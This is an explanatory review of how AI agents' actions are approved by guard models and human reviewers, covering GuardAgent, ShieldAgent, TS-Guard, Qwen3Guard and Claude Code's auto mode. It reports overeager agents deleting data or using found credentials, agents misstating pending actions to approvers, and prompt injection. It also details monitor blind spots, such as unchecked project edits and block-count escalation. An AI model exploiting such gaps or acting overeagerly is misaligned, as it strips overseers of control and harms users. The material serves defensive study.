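# Guard models and human approval for AI agents: the studies, the attacks they measured and the defences they propose

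## How an AI agent's action gets approved

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can run a command on a computer, fill in a web form, send an email or pay an invoice. Some of these actions do irreversible damage, so developers commonly build in an approval gate, a point where a proposed action waits for permission to run. The approver can be a person (a reviewer) or a second language model (a guard model, or guard). A product can also use both, with the guard handling routine actions and passing doubtful ones to a reviewer, which is called escalation.

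### One action, from proposal to log

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to tidy up a test database, and the agent proposes deleting a table named `customers_old`. The table is still intact, because the model has only produced a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments. Here it names the database tool and the command `DROP TABLE customers_old`. The runtime, which is the ordinary software around the model, receives the tool call and either executes it or holds it back. Products differ in which checks they include and in what order, but a full sequence begins with the saved settings.

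The runtime compares the call with any allow rules, which let matching actions run without a new request. Users often create these rules in passing, by clicking "always allow" on an earlier request. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that saving approvals this way was the most common method of sparing users repeated requests. They also judged it the worst method for long-term security, because every click widens what the agent may do without asking and few products help users narrow it again. If the developer clicked "always allow" on a database command last week, and the rule is broad enough to cover deletions, the call now deletes the table without review by a guard or a person.

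A call that matches no rule may still run without a request for approval. Some products ask about every command. Others let the agent work freely inside a sandbox, an environment with limited access to files and the network, and ask only when an action would reach outside it. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut the number of requests in its coding agent, Claude Code, by 84%. With this approach, the user isn't asked about harmful actions that the sandbox settings already permit. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database (the live one, not a test copy), which Wang and colleagues trace to a sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to production resources during a development task.

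If the deletion does trigger a check, the guard receives the proposed call, usually with the user's task and some of the session so far, and returns a verdict of allow, block or escalate. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who use the company's kit for building agents, recommends giving the guard or reviewer the exact proposed action and only as much context as the judgment needs. The guide also warns that some automatic checks run only on the input to the first agent or the output of the last one. Where several agents pass work to one another, a developer who wants a check on every call has to attach it to the tool itself.

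When a call is escalated, OpenAI's kit pauses the run and records an interruption instead of executing the call. The developer's application receives a list of pending requests and a saved state. It shows each request to a reviewer, enters the decision and resumes the same run from the saved state, possibly hours later. For the cybersecurity case, OpenAI adds that the system should fail closed, meaning that a review that times out counts as a refusal.

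Approval requests vary a lot in what they show the reviewer. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT Actions and an agent named Manus, in its default settings, asked questions with no context. They also found that Claude Code showed the raw command, and that file edits appeared as a comparison of the old text with the new. A database engineer can probably judge the deletion from the raw command, but a sales manager probably cannot.

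If the call is approved, the runtime executes it and, in a well-built system, logs the decision and the outcome. But *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) audited ten agent runtimes and, based on a reading of their programming interfaces, found none that produces an approval record an outsider could verify. The runtimes typically store the approval in their saved state as an unsigned yes-or-no flag.

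### Four places where approval can fail

The guard can misjudge the action. A table called `customers_old` looks obsolete, but the billing system might read it every night, and the developer's request doesn't mention billing. Wang and colleagues argue that better models will not remove this kind of error, because a fact missing from the request is unavailable to any model. This is true of things only the user knows, such as how much risk she will accept, but less so of the billing system, since a guard with permission to query the database's access records could check whether billing reads the table.

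A reviewer may also approve a request without examining it. According to Wang and colleagues, a single task in Claude Code, such as reorganising a login module, can trigger dozens of approval requests. The worry is approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate.

The request can also misdescribe the action. If the agent writes the text on the approval screen, it may write "remove an unused temporary table" for a command that deletes something else, and a careful reviewer who relies on that text will approve the command without knowing what it deletes. Kodathala and colleagues cite practitioners' reports of agents that misstated pending actions to their approvers. An agent can do this without intending to deceive, for example if it has confused two tables.

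The runtime can also execute an action the reviewer did not approve. For example, a reviewer may approve deleting one table, but the call's arguments change before the runtime executes it, or the approval covers the whole session and a different call uses it. Effect binding prevents this by guaranteeing that an approval is valid only for the exact action approved.

Fixing one of these failures does not fix the others. A more accurate guard is no use if a different command runs after the check, and a system with perfect effect binding will still delete the wrong table if a tired reviewer approves the deletion. Kodathala and colleagues, who focus on what the approver sees, what the approver's device signs and what then executes, concede that a person can still approve a harmful action that the screen displays accurately.

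### Why an agent proposes something dangerous

The same command can reach the approval step for different reasons. In an engineering post from March 2026, Anthropic distinguishes honest mistakes and overeager behaviour from prompt injection.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it gets a fact wrong, typically about how far the consequences of its action reach. For example, it might treat the table as part of the test database when other teams share it. An overeager action serves the user's goal but exceeds what the user authorised, as when the developer asks only for a faster query and the agent proposes to delete the table because it slows the query down. Anthropic's examples are an agent that uses a credential it happened to find and one that deletes something it judged to be in the way. The company notes that such actions are hard to catch because they look like reasonable problem-solving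 and involve no hostile reasoning.

In a prompt injection, an outsider tries to redirect the agent by planting instructions in content it will read, such as a web page, a file or an incoming email. This can work because a language model receives the user's request and the page's content as text in the same context, and no fully dependable mechanism keeps it from treating a sentence on the page as an order. Wang and colleagues point out that a guard may be vulnerable to the same attack as the agent. They add that users can increase the risk themselves, since someone who tells an agent to read a file and follow its instructions has nominally authorised whatever the file contains.

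*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists documented prompt-injection vulnerabilities in two of the five browser agents it catalogues. Security researchers had shown that one of them, Perplexity's Comet, could execute content on a malicious web page as a command.

An approver needs facts about the database to catch an honest mistake, and needs to know what the developer authorised to catch an overeager deletion. An injected deletion is easiest to recognise if the approver knows where the instruction came from. A guard's score on injected instructions is therefore poor evidence of how it will handle overeager actions, even when the commands are identical.

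### Misses and false alarms

Any approver can make two kinds of error. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions that the approver allows. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of safe actions that it stops. The two rates are shares of different totals, which are usually very unequal.

For example, an agent might propose 10 dangerous actions and 1,000 safe ones to a guard that misses 20% of dangerous actions and raises false alarms on 5% of safe ones.

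| | Stopped | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Safe actions | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| All actions | 58 | 952 | 1,010 |

Two dangerous actions get through. Of the 58 stops only 8 are real, about 14%, even though the guard is right about 95% of the safe actions. For *D* dangerous and *S* safe actions, a miss rate *m* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the general formula is:

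share of stops that are real = *D*(1 − *m*) / [*D*(1 − *m*) + *S* × *f*]

When *S* is far larger than *D*, the false-alarm rate affects this share much more than the miss rate does. Cutting the miss rate to zero raises the share only to 10 of 60, or 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% instead raises it to 8 of 18, or 44%, though the guard still misses the same two dangerous actions. Overall accuracy is nearly useless as a summary here, because this guard gets about 95% of its 1,010 decisions right, while a guard that allowed everything would get 99%.

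Errors also add up along the sequence. Suppose the guard escalates the 58 actions it stopped to a reviewer, who approves 2 of the 8 dangerous ones after a long run of harmless requests. Counting the 2 the guard missed, 4 of the 10 dangerous actions run, so the gate as a whole has a miss rate of 40%, double the guard's.

The proportion of agents' actions that are dangerous in practice is hard to estimate. According to Darwin AI, a software vendor that summarised Anthropic's research on how customers use its models, 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible. That figure is second-hand, and irreversible actions can be harmless, as most emails to customers are. Still, a guess of one dangerous action in a hundred does not seem too low, and the true proportion may well be smaller.

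### How common approval gates are

Wang and colleagues catalogued 21 widely used coding, computer-use and enterprise agents as of April 2026. They found that 15 rely on some form of runtime approval, a gate that holds an action while the agent is at work, and Kodathala and colleagues cite this count. The catalogue draws on official documentation, engineering blogs, system cards (developers' reports on a system's abilities and risks) and public incident reports. Two researchers independently classified a random fifth of the papers and systems and reconciled their categories. One then classified the rest, and the other spot-checked the results.

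The survey counted any system that shipped at least one approval mechanism, whether or not the system relied on it. Some of the systems, such as LangChain, are toolkits that have an approval gate only if a developer adds one. The total of 15 may also be slightly high, because the paper's detailed listing of approval mechanisms names only 13 production systems. Approval gates are still standard, and among the protections in the survey, only limits on what an agent can access were more common, at 16 of 21.

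Researchers have given the gates far less attention, and only 5 of the survey's 59 academic papers offer a runtime approval mechanism. The adoption figures are weak evidence that human participation is better than full automation, though Wang and colleagues treat them as large-scale validation of it. An approval prompt is easy to build and moves responsibility onto the user, which could make it popular whether or not it stops anything. Wang and colleagues also call current human participation "broken".

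The AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, describes when 30 agents available at the end of 2025 ask for human approval. Three are command-line agents that ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as file edits and commands, and four are browser agents that ask only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent waits for approval at a checkout, while Comet continues without such approval steps once the user has started it. In HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses build their own agents, actions require approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically, such as when a customer record changes, can work in the background without it. The Index relies on public information rather than tests, and developers gave substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 entries.

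Approval settings change quickly. Wang and colleagues wrote in spring 2026 that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to determine whether an action is safe. According to Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier now checks each tool call in place of the usual prompts on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, so no person reviews the actions it allows. Claude Code goes back to manual approval if the agent cannot make progress, which Anthropic defines as three blocks in a row or twenty across a session.

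## Guard models built to judge agent actions

Developers had safety filters for language models before agents became common. These filters read what a user typed or what the model answered, and flag text in categories such as violence or hate speech. They get little useful information when the output is an action. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web agent that must not buy alcohol for an underage user. The agent's output is a click on a button. The same click is fine if the user is forty, so a guard can't judge it without knowing the rule, the user's age and roughly what is in the basket.

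Xiang and colleagues tested Llama Guard, Meta's filter for harmful text, on two sets of agent actions in which about half of the actions broke a rule. It judged 50.3% of one set and 51.0% of the other correctly, about the same as random guessing, because it allowed nearly everything. It missed 97% of the rule-breaking actions in the first set and 98% in the second. Llama Guard was not built to judge agent actions, so these results reflect a mismatch of tasks more than a bad filter.

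### Turning a written rule into a program

GuardAgent is a language-model agent whose only job is to check another agent. The developer supplies the rules in ordinary language and describes the agent to protect and the format of its logs. For each case, GuardAgent also receives the user's input and the protected agent's log, which contains that agent's reasoning and proposed action.

The check has two stages. First, GuardAgent's language model writes a plan. For the alcohol rule, it would list the key terms (age, restricted goods) and pick out the part of the rule that applies to this user, who is 16 according to her profile. It would then find in the log what the agent is about to buy, and specify how a program should compare the purchase with the rule. In the second stage, the model writes that program in Python and an ordinary interpreter runs it. The result is 0 for allow or 1 for deny,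 with the reasons for a denial. If the program crashes, the model reads the error message and tries again.

The model gets help at both stages. GuardAgent stores past cases and shows the model those whose text most resembles the current one. It also gives the model a list of ready-made functions to build the program from, since models easily make up functions that don't exist. When Xiang and colleagues removed the relevant functions and the code examples, accuracy on one of their benchmarks fell from 98.7% to 90.8%.

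Writing a program helps because the program applies the rule literally. In one test case, a nurse asked a hospital agent a question that required both the medication and diagnosis databases, but nurses may not open the diagnosis database. A language model that had the rules but wrote no program added the diagnosis database to the nurse's permissions and allowed the query. GuardAgent's program refused it. GuardAgent's language model must still recognize when a rule applies. With GPT-4, GuardAgent did worse on a broad rule about films, music and videos than on the other rules, because it did not recognize that the rule covered some of the queries.

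The alcohol rule is only an example, and GuardAgent was tested with other rules on two benchmarks. EICU-AC, the hospital benchmark, has 316 cases in which a physician, a nurse or an administrator asks about intensive-care records, and the guard must decide whether that role may see the data. Mind2Web-SC has 200 web tasks and six rules, such as no car hire without a driving licence and no hotel booking under 18. Depending on the language model, GuardAgent was right in 98.4% to 99.1% of the hospital cases and 83.5% to 93.0% of the web cases. The same models without the program step scored 92.1% to 98.4% and 76.5% to 82.5%. Writing the rules into the working agent's own instructions harmed its work far more than a separate guard did. The hospital agent, running on GPT-4, then handled only 3.2% of permitted questions correctly.

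In the web tests, GuardAgent's errors varied with the model it ran on. With GPT-4, it missed 20 of the 100 forbidden actions and raised no false alarms. With Llama 3.3, it missed 6, and the published precision implies that it also stopped 8 of the 100 permitted actions. Xiang and colleagues also report that GuardAgent left 100% of the agents' permitted work intact with every model. That can't be right, because their own definition counts a wrongly denied action as a failure, and the precision figure for Llama 3.1 implies 14 such denials.

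These conditions were also easy because the rules are short and exact, the user's profile contains every fact the guard needs, and nobody tries to deceive it. Judging the deletion of `customers_old` would be harder, since neither the rules nor the log would include anything about billing.

### Policies too long for a prompt

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) presents a guard for policies as long as a company handbook, which are harder to fit into a prompt than six rules. Most of the work happens before the guard sees any action. GPT-4o extracts individual policies from the documents, which can include legislation such as the EU AI Act. It then translates each policy into a formal rule about statements that are either true or false, in a notation that can express order in time, for example that a confirmation must come before a deletion. Further passes split vague rules into checkable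 ones and merge duplicates. Human experts can correct the result, but this step is optional. ShieldAgent then groups the rules by action, so that a purchase does not trigger a check of the rules on deleting data.

When the protected agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules for that action and plans how to check whether each statement in them is true. It can search the earlier steps of the session, ask a small model a yes-or-no question, or call a moderation service for text, images or video. Searching earlier steps lets it handle sequences of actions, because the current action alone doesn't show, for example, whether the user confirmed. A program then checks each rule against the answers.

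One broken rule does not automatically lead to a block. GPT-4o may have extracted a rule badly, or the rule may matter little, so each rule carries a weight learned from labelled examples. ShieldAgent compares two situations that differ only in whether the action runs:

*P*(situation) = exp(sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies) / *Z*

allow if *P*(action runs) − *P*(action does not run) ≥ *ε*

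*Z* scales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1, and *ε* is a threshold the developer chooses, with higher values making the guard stricter. Suppose the only relevant rule has a weight of 2 and requires confirmation before a deletion, and the user has not confirmed. Deleting breaks the rule and scores exp(0) = 1, while not deleting satisfies it and scores exp(2) ≈ 7.4. The probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88, so the difference is −0.76, and with a threshold of 0 ShieldAgent blocks the deletion. If the user had confirmed, both situations would satisfy the rule, the difference would be 0 and the deletion would run.

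Chen and colleagues built their own benchmark, ShieldAgent-Bench, from 960 instructions for a web agent in six environments, including a shop and the code-hosting platform GitLab. They recorded the agent obeying the policies, then recorded it breaking them under two kinds of attack, one through its memory and one through the web pages it visited. Human annotators reviewed the labels. The figures below are averages over the two kinds of attack.

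| Guard | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Share of broken rules identified | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole policy in one prompt | 74.6% | 7.1% | 31.5% | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o, one rule at a time | 81.8% | 16.6% | 72.0% | 77.7 |
| GuardAgent | 83.1% | 12.5% | 63.0% | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 90.1% | 32.5 |

ShieldAgent is clearly the best of the four, though the paper's headline comparisons favour it. Chen and colleagues claim an 11.3% gain over earlier methods and a 58.2% saving in time, but the arithmetic shows that both figures compare it with GPT-4o checking one rule at a time. GuardAgent is more accurate than that baseline, and ShieldAgent's lead over it is 8 percentage points. ShieldAgent also takes five times as long as a single prompt. The "recall of 90.1%" in the paper's summary is the share of broken rules that ShieldAgent identified, so it does not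 mean that ShieldAgent missed 9.9% of dangerous actions.

Chen and colleagues also tested the guards live. Each guard checked a web agent step by step and sent it feedback, and the researchers counted how many of the completed tasks complied with policy. On GitLab, the share rose from 22.8% without a guard to 36.1% with GuardAgent and 50.7% with ShieldAgent. On a maps site, the easiest of the six environments, ShieldAgent raised it from 67.9% to 80.5%. About half of the completed GitLab tasks therefore still broke a policy with ShieldAgent, even though it judges recorded cases with 91% accuracy. One likely reason is that a task has many steps, and one missed violation makes the whole task non-compliant. Another is that an agent may not follow the warnings it receives.

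### Sending feedback instead of ending the run

GuardAgent and ShieldAgent make several calls to a language model for each check, which is slow for an agent that acts every few seconds. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a single small model, TS-Guard, to judge each tool call in one pass, and measured 1.36 seconds per check.

TS-Guard reads the user's request, the earlier steps, the proposed call and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short analysis and then answers three questions in order: whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to a prompt injection, and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe. Mou and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a formula scores them. Each wrong answer costs a third of a point:

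reward = 1 − ⅓ × (number of the three answers that are wrong)

In their comparison, a version that earned its reward from the safety rating alone raised more false alarms.

The more unusual part of Mou and colleagues' design is TS-Flow, which responds to an unsafe rating by adding TS-Guard's analysis to the text the agent reads. The agent can then drop the injected instruction and continue the user's task. LlamaFirewall, an open-source guard system, instead ends the agent's run when it detects an attack. This also ends the user's task, even if the task was legitimate and the attack came from one poisoned web page.

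The two approaches were compared on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which injected instructions conflict with a user's task in banking, travel or office work. The agent ran on GPT-4o.

| | Injected tasks completed | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| TS-Guard, ending the run | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| TS-Guard, sending feedback | 1.2% | 42.8% |

Feedback protected the agent about as well as ending the run did, and the agent finished twice as many of the user's tasks. The gain over having no guard depends on the agent. With a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, the completion rate for injected tasks fell from 17.6% to 1.8%, but the rate for the user's tasks stayed at about 43%. Fuller feedback also protected this agent better. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, it completed 7.0% of injected tasks when it received the full analysis and 26.0% when it received only the rating.

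Mou and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not use the feedback, particularly because they trained the guard separately from the agents it advises. An agent that ignores the advice once only loses a turn, as long as TS-Guard also recognises the next attempt.

### Classifiers for text, applied to actions

A developer who doesn't want to build any of this could try a general safety classifier. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2025) describes one with a fixed list of nine harms: violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, self-harm, unethical acts, political falsehoods, copyright violation and attempts to override a model's instructions. Qwen3Guard reads a user's message or a model's response and labels it safe, controversial or unsafe. Strict mode treats controversial content as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe.

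The Qwen Team tested its guard model on collections of labelled text. The largest version averaged an F1 score of 90.0 on seven English benchmarks for user messages. F1 combines the share of harmful texts found with the share of alarms that were correct. But the 90.0 average uses the better of the model's two modes on each benchmark, which a developer can't pick in advance. With either mode fixed, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a competing classifier, PolyGuard.

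The nine harms do not include deleting a table the user needed or buying something the user may not buy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard avoids this limit because the developer writes the policy and supplies it with the text to be labelled. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models, with 120 and 20 billion parameters, that reason from the policy to a label and show their reasoning. A developer could write the alcohol rule into the policy and include the user's age and the basket's contents in the text. The model would then have the information it needs to judge the click, but only because the developer's software had gathered it.

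In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI recommends the models where developers lack examples to train a classifier and where good, explainable labels matter more than speed. The trade outlet Maginative reported in *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* that the larger model scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, against 43.2% for GPT-5. TechInformed relayed OpenAI's caution that classifiers trained on large labelled collections can still do better on some complex risks. These results are about labelling content, so they are weak evidence of how well the models would judge a shell command.

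Mou and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard directly on tool calls, using TS-Bench, their collection of 7,188 recorded calls from three sources. In the calls from AgentHarm, the user asks for something harmful. Those from Agent Security Bench contain injected instructions, and about half of the attack tools are malicious by name and description. In AgentDojo, the injected instructions involve ordinary tools, such as the one for sending email. Mou and colleagues publish accuracy and recall, from which the two error rates can be calculated. All figures are for strict mode.

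| Source of the calls | Error | TS-Guard | GPT-4o | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Miss rate | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| | False-alarm rate | 46% | 78% | 31% |
| Agent Security Bench | Miss rate | 6% | 40% | 92% |
| | False-alarm rate | 4% | 29% | 3% |
| AgentDojo | Miss rate | 11% | 0% | 98% |
| | False-alarm rate | 7% | 62% | 1% |

Qwen3Guard does reasonably well when the user's request is itself harmful, but it misses nearly all the harm when an attacker redirects an innocent request. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o catches every dangerous call but also blocks most of the safe ones, apparently because any trace of an injection in the history makes it more likely to block whatever the agent does next.

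TS-Guard has the best balance, but it stopped nearly half of the safe calls from AgentHarm. Its accuracy on that set was still 85% because most of the calls are unsafe. In loose mode, which blocks only the calls rated "unsafe", its miss rate on AgentDojo rose from 11% to 47%. Its error rates on Agent Security Bench are low partly because Mou and colleagues trained it on three of that benchmark's ten subject areas, though they tested it on the other seven.

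### Who tested which guard

Nearly all of these numbers come from people with a guard of their own to promote. Xiang and colleagues tested GuardAgent on benchmarks they had created, and Chen and colleagues and Mou and colleagues did the same for ShieldAgent and TS-Guard, although both teams added existing benchmarks. When ShieldAgent outperformed GuardAgent, the two teams shared an author, Bo Li. That makes a careless set-up of GuardAgent less likely, but it does not make the comparison independent. Mou and colleagues could not run ShieldAgent because its code was unavailable, so they estimated its speed, at about 10 seconds per check, and left its accuracy out. (The "ShieldAgent-THU" in their results is a different model.)

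Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built none of the five guards, but their paper, *Shall We Approve?*, introduces a competing system. They tested TS-Guard, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard with the same coding agent. On SABER, a benchmark of risky coding tasks, 16.0% to 18.8% of tasks ended in harm with one of these guards, compared with 19.7% with no guard. On YoloFS-Ext, where the danger is inside a program that the command starts, the range was 62.7% to 94.1%, compared with 71.6% with no guard. They did not test GuardAgent or ShieldAgent.

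| Guard | Reads | Outputs | After a block | Tested by its authors on | Tested by others on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent | Written rules, description of the agent, user's input, agent's log | Allow or deny, with reasons | Action denied | EICU-AC, Mind2Web-SC | ShieldAgent-Bench and three existing benchmarks (Chen and colleagues, one shared author) |
| ShieldAgent | Rules extracted from policy documents, current action and surroundings, earlier steps | Safe or unsafe, broken rules, explanation | In the live test, feedback to the agent | ShieldAgent-Bench, ST-WebAgentBench, VWA-Adv, AgentHarm | Speed only, as an estimate (Mou and colleagues) |
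| TS-Guard | User's request, earlier steps, proposed call, tool descriptions | Analysis, harmfulness of the request, link to an injection, three-level rating | With TS-Flow, feedback to the agent, which revises its plan | TS-Bench, AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench, AgentHarm | SABER, YoloFS-Ext (Wu and colleagues) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Developer's policy and any text | Label under that policy, with reasoning | Developer's choice | Internal test with multiple policies | SABER, YoloFS-Ext (Wu and colleagues) |
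| Qwen3Guard | User's message or model's response | Three-level label and type of harm | Developer's choice | Text-moderation benchmarks | TS-Bench (Mou and colleagues); SABER, YoloFS-Ext (Wu and colleagues) |

In all of these tests, a language model was the approver, and people only labelled the correct answers. None of the guards escalated doubtful actions to a reviewer. TS-Guard and Qwen3Guard have a middle rating that could be used for this, but the tests counted "controversial" as either a block or a pass, so they can't show whether asking a person about those cases would have caught more dangerous calls or only produced more approval requests.

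## Claude Code's auto mode: a classifier in place of the reviewer

In Claude Code's auto mode, a guard model decides most of the requests that would otherwise go to the user. It runs in a widely used product and, unlike the guards in the previous section, can hand control back to a person, though only after repeated blocks. Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes three incidents the company had in mind. One agent misread an instruction and deleted code branches on a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness and tuned auto mode to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes.

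### Which actions reach the classifier

Claude Code sorts proposed actions into three tiers. Actions in the first tier run immediately because they use a tool that can't change anything, such as file search, or match one of the user's allow rules. Auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as a rule approving every Python command. Anthropic admits that its list of such rules will never be complete.

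The second tier covers changes to files inside the project folder, which also run without a check. Anthropic allows this for speed, and because version control keeps earlier versions of the files, so the developer can review the edits later.

Everything else is in the third tier and goes to the classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests, calls to external services and changes to files outside the project. Deleting the table `customers_old` takes a database command, so the classifier would check it. If the agent removed the same customers from a data file in the project folder, the edit would run unchecked.

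The classifier is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the March version, and it works in two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no on whether to block the action, without reasoning, and is told to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass this stage and run. If the answer is to block, the model reads the same material again, reasons step by step and gives a final verdict. The two prompts differ only in their last instruction, so the second stage can reuse nearly all of the first stage's computation.

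The classifier is instructed to judge a command by what it would actually do. For example, it should judge a script the agent has just written by its contents, and treat a chain of commands as one action. It then checks the action against more than twenty block rules, which cover irreversible destruction, data leaks, weakened security, untrusted code or services, skipped reviews, and interference with other people's work. A few actions are exempt, such as installing software packages that the project already lists.

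The last step is to check the action against the user's intent. Under the prompt, anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to clean up branches does not authorise deleting a batch of them. By the same rule, a request to tidy up a test database would not authorise deleting `customers_old`, because the agent picked the table.

### What the classifier can't see

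The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose and the results of its tool calls before passing the session to the classifier.

Auto mode removes the agent's prose from the classifier's input because the agent can use it to argue for an action. It might write that the user approved the action earlier, or that a resource certainly belongs to it, which could mislead the classifier. Auto mode removes tool results because they can carry injected instructions. If a planted instruction leads the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier can detect that the user never asked for anything of the kind without seeing the instruction.

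The drawback is that the classifier can't determine where a detail came from. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent cancels job `abc123`, the classifier can't distinguish between an agent that looked up the owner and one that guessed. Likewise, if the agent ran a query showing that the billing system reads `customers_old` every night, the classifier would not receive the result.

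Anthropic tested two other arrangements. The classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions when Anthropic left in the prose and the results, possibly because the transcript was longer and contained more of the agent's framing. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well as the prose and the results, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

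The agent itself still reads web pages and files, so a separate scan examines each tool result before the agent receives it. If the content looks like a prompt injection, the scan doesn't block it but adds a warning to distrust it and keep to the user's request. To succeed, an injection has to redirect the agent despite any warning, and the resulting action must then look to the classifier like something the user wanted.

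Subagents, which the main agent starts to handle part of a task, need extra checks. A subagent receives the main agent's orders where a user's messages would normally be, so every order would look authorised to a classifier watching the subagent. Claude Code therefore checks the task when the main agent delegates it. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, but if it finds a problem at that point, Claude Code only adds a warning to the results.

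### Blocks and the return to manual approval

As with TS-Flow, a blocked agent receives the reason for the block. It is also instructed to find a safer way to proceed and not to work around the block, so most false alarms require only one retry. After 3 consecutive blocks or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval or, if the agent is unattended, ends the run.

This form of escalation depends on how often the classifier has blocked the agent, not on how uncertain the classifier is about a particular action. If the classifier allows a borderline action, the action runs without a reviewer being notified.

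### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three datasets: 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | False-alarm rate, ordinary work | Miss rate, real overeager actions | Miss rate, artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

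The second stage reconsiders only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can lift blocks but not add them. It therefore cannot raise the false-alarm rate or lower the miss rate. Suppose again that an agent proposes 1,000 safe actions and 10 dangerous ones. The first stage alone would stop about 94 of them, 9 of which are dangerous. With both stages, the classifier stops about 12, 8 of which are dangerous. The second stage removes 81 false alarms but lets through one more dangerous action. That is a good trade for a product that people will switch off if it interrupts them, unless the extra miss does serious harm, such as damaging a production database.

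The 17% is a rough figure. It corresponds to 9 misses in 52 actions, and a standard 95% interval, the range of true miss rates that fit such a result reasonably well, is about 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions, since three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic doesn't explain the figure, but may have averaged several runs. The measured difference between the stages is five or six actions.

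The way Anthropic collected the 52 actions probably makes the classifier look better than it is. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may well be harder to catch. Anthropic also used the set to tune the first stage and to compare options for what the classifier should read.

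Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls behind the 0.4% false-alarm rate include file searches and project edits, which never reach the classifier and so can't produce a false alarm. If the calls do include them, the rate among actions the classifier judged is higher than 0.4%.

### Danger recognised, consent misread

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. For instance, it identified a command as a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a project's code, but took the user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change awaiting review) as consent. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering later actions too. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the prompt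 but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

If those misses came from the same 52 actions, "most" could mean as few as five. The finding is still plausible, because how far a permission extends is often unclear to people too. For example, teams would disagree strongly about whether a clean-up should include a force-push. A model that knew more about what commands do would not necessarily judge this correctly.

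Other guards have similar trouble. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether guards follow the user's authorisation when the operation stays the same but the permission changes. It uses 40 scenarios, each in four versions. A model that reviewed the cases directly got all four versions right in 22 scenarios, and the best of the four methods in the comparison did so in 34. The scenarios were written for the test, so these scores don't indicate how often guards go wrong in practice.

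### An independent test with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) studied where a user's permission ends. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, divided equally among deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also contains other people's jobs with similar names. For every request, fixed rules determined exactly which targets the user had authorised.

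The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode, worked in an imitation of a real system and attempted 253 actions that changed something. Claude Opus judged each action against the list of authorised targets, and a person who checked 50 of these judgments agreed with 44. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, a miss rate of 81.0%. This rate is a share of the unsafe actions, not of the 128 requests.

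Many of these misses never reached the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited the file that recorded the system's state. Project edits belong to the second tier, which runs without the classifier's review. Ji and colleagues counted 93 such edits, 51 of them unsafe, and all 93 ran. They stress that the agent used the tool at hand and was not trying to evade anything. The classifier allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions that it did judge.

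| | Anthropic | Ji and colleagues, all actions | Ji and colleagues, classifier only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of unsafe actions | Real sessions at Anthropic | Ambiguous requests in an imitation system | The same, without project edits |
| Unsafe actions | 52 | 142 | 91 |
| Allowed | About 9 | 115 | 64 |
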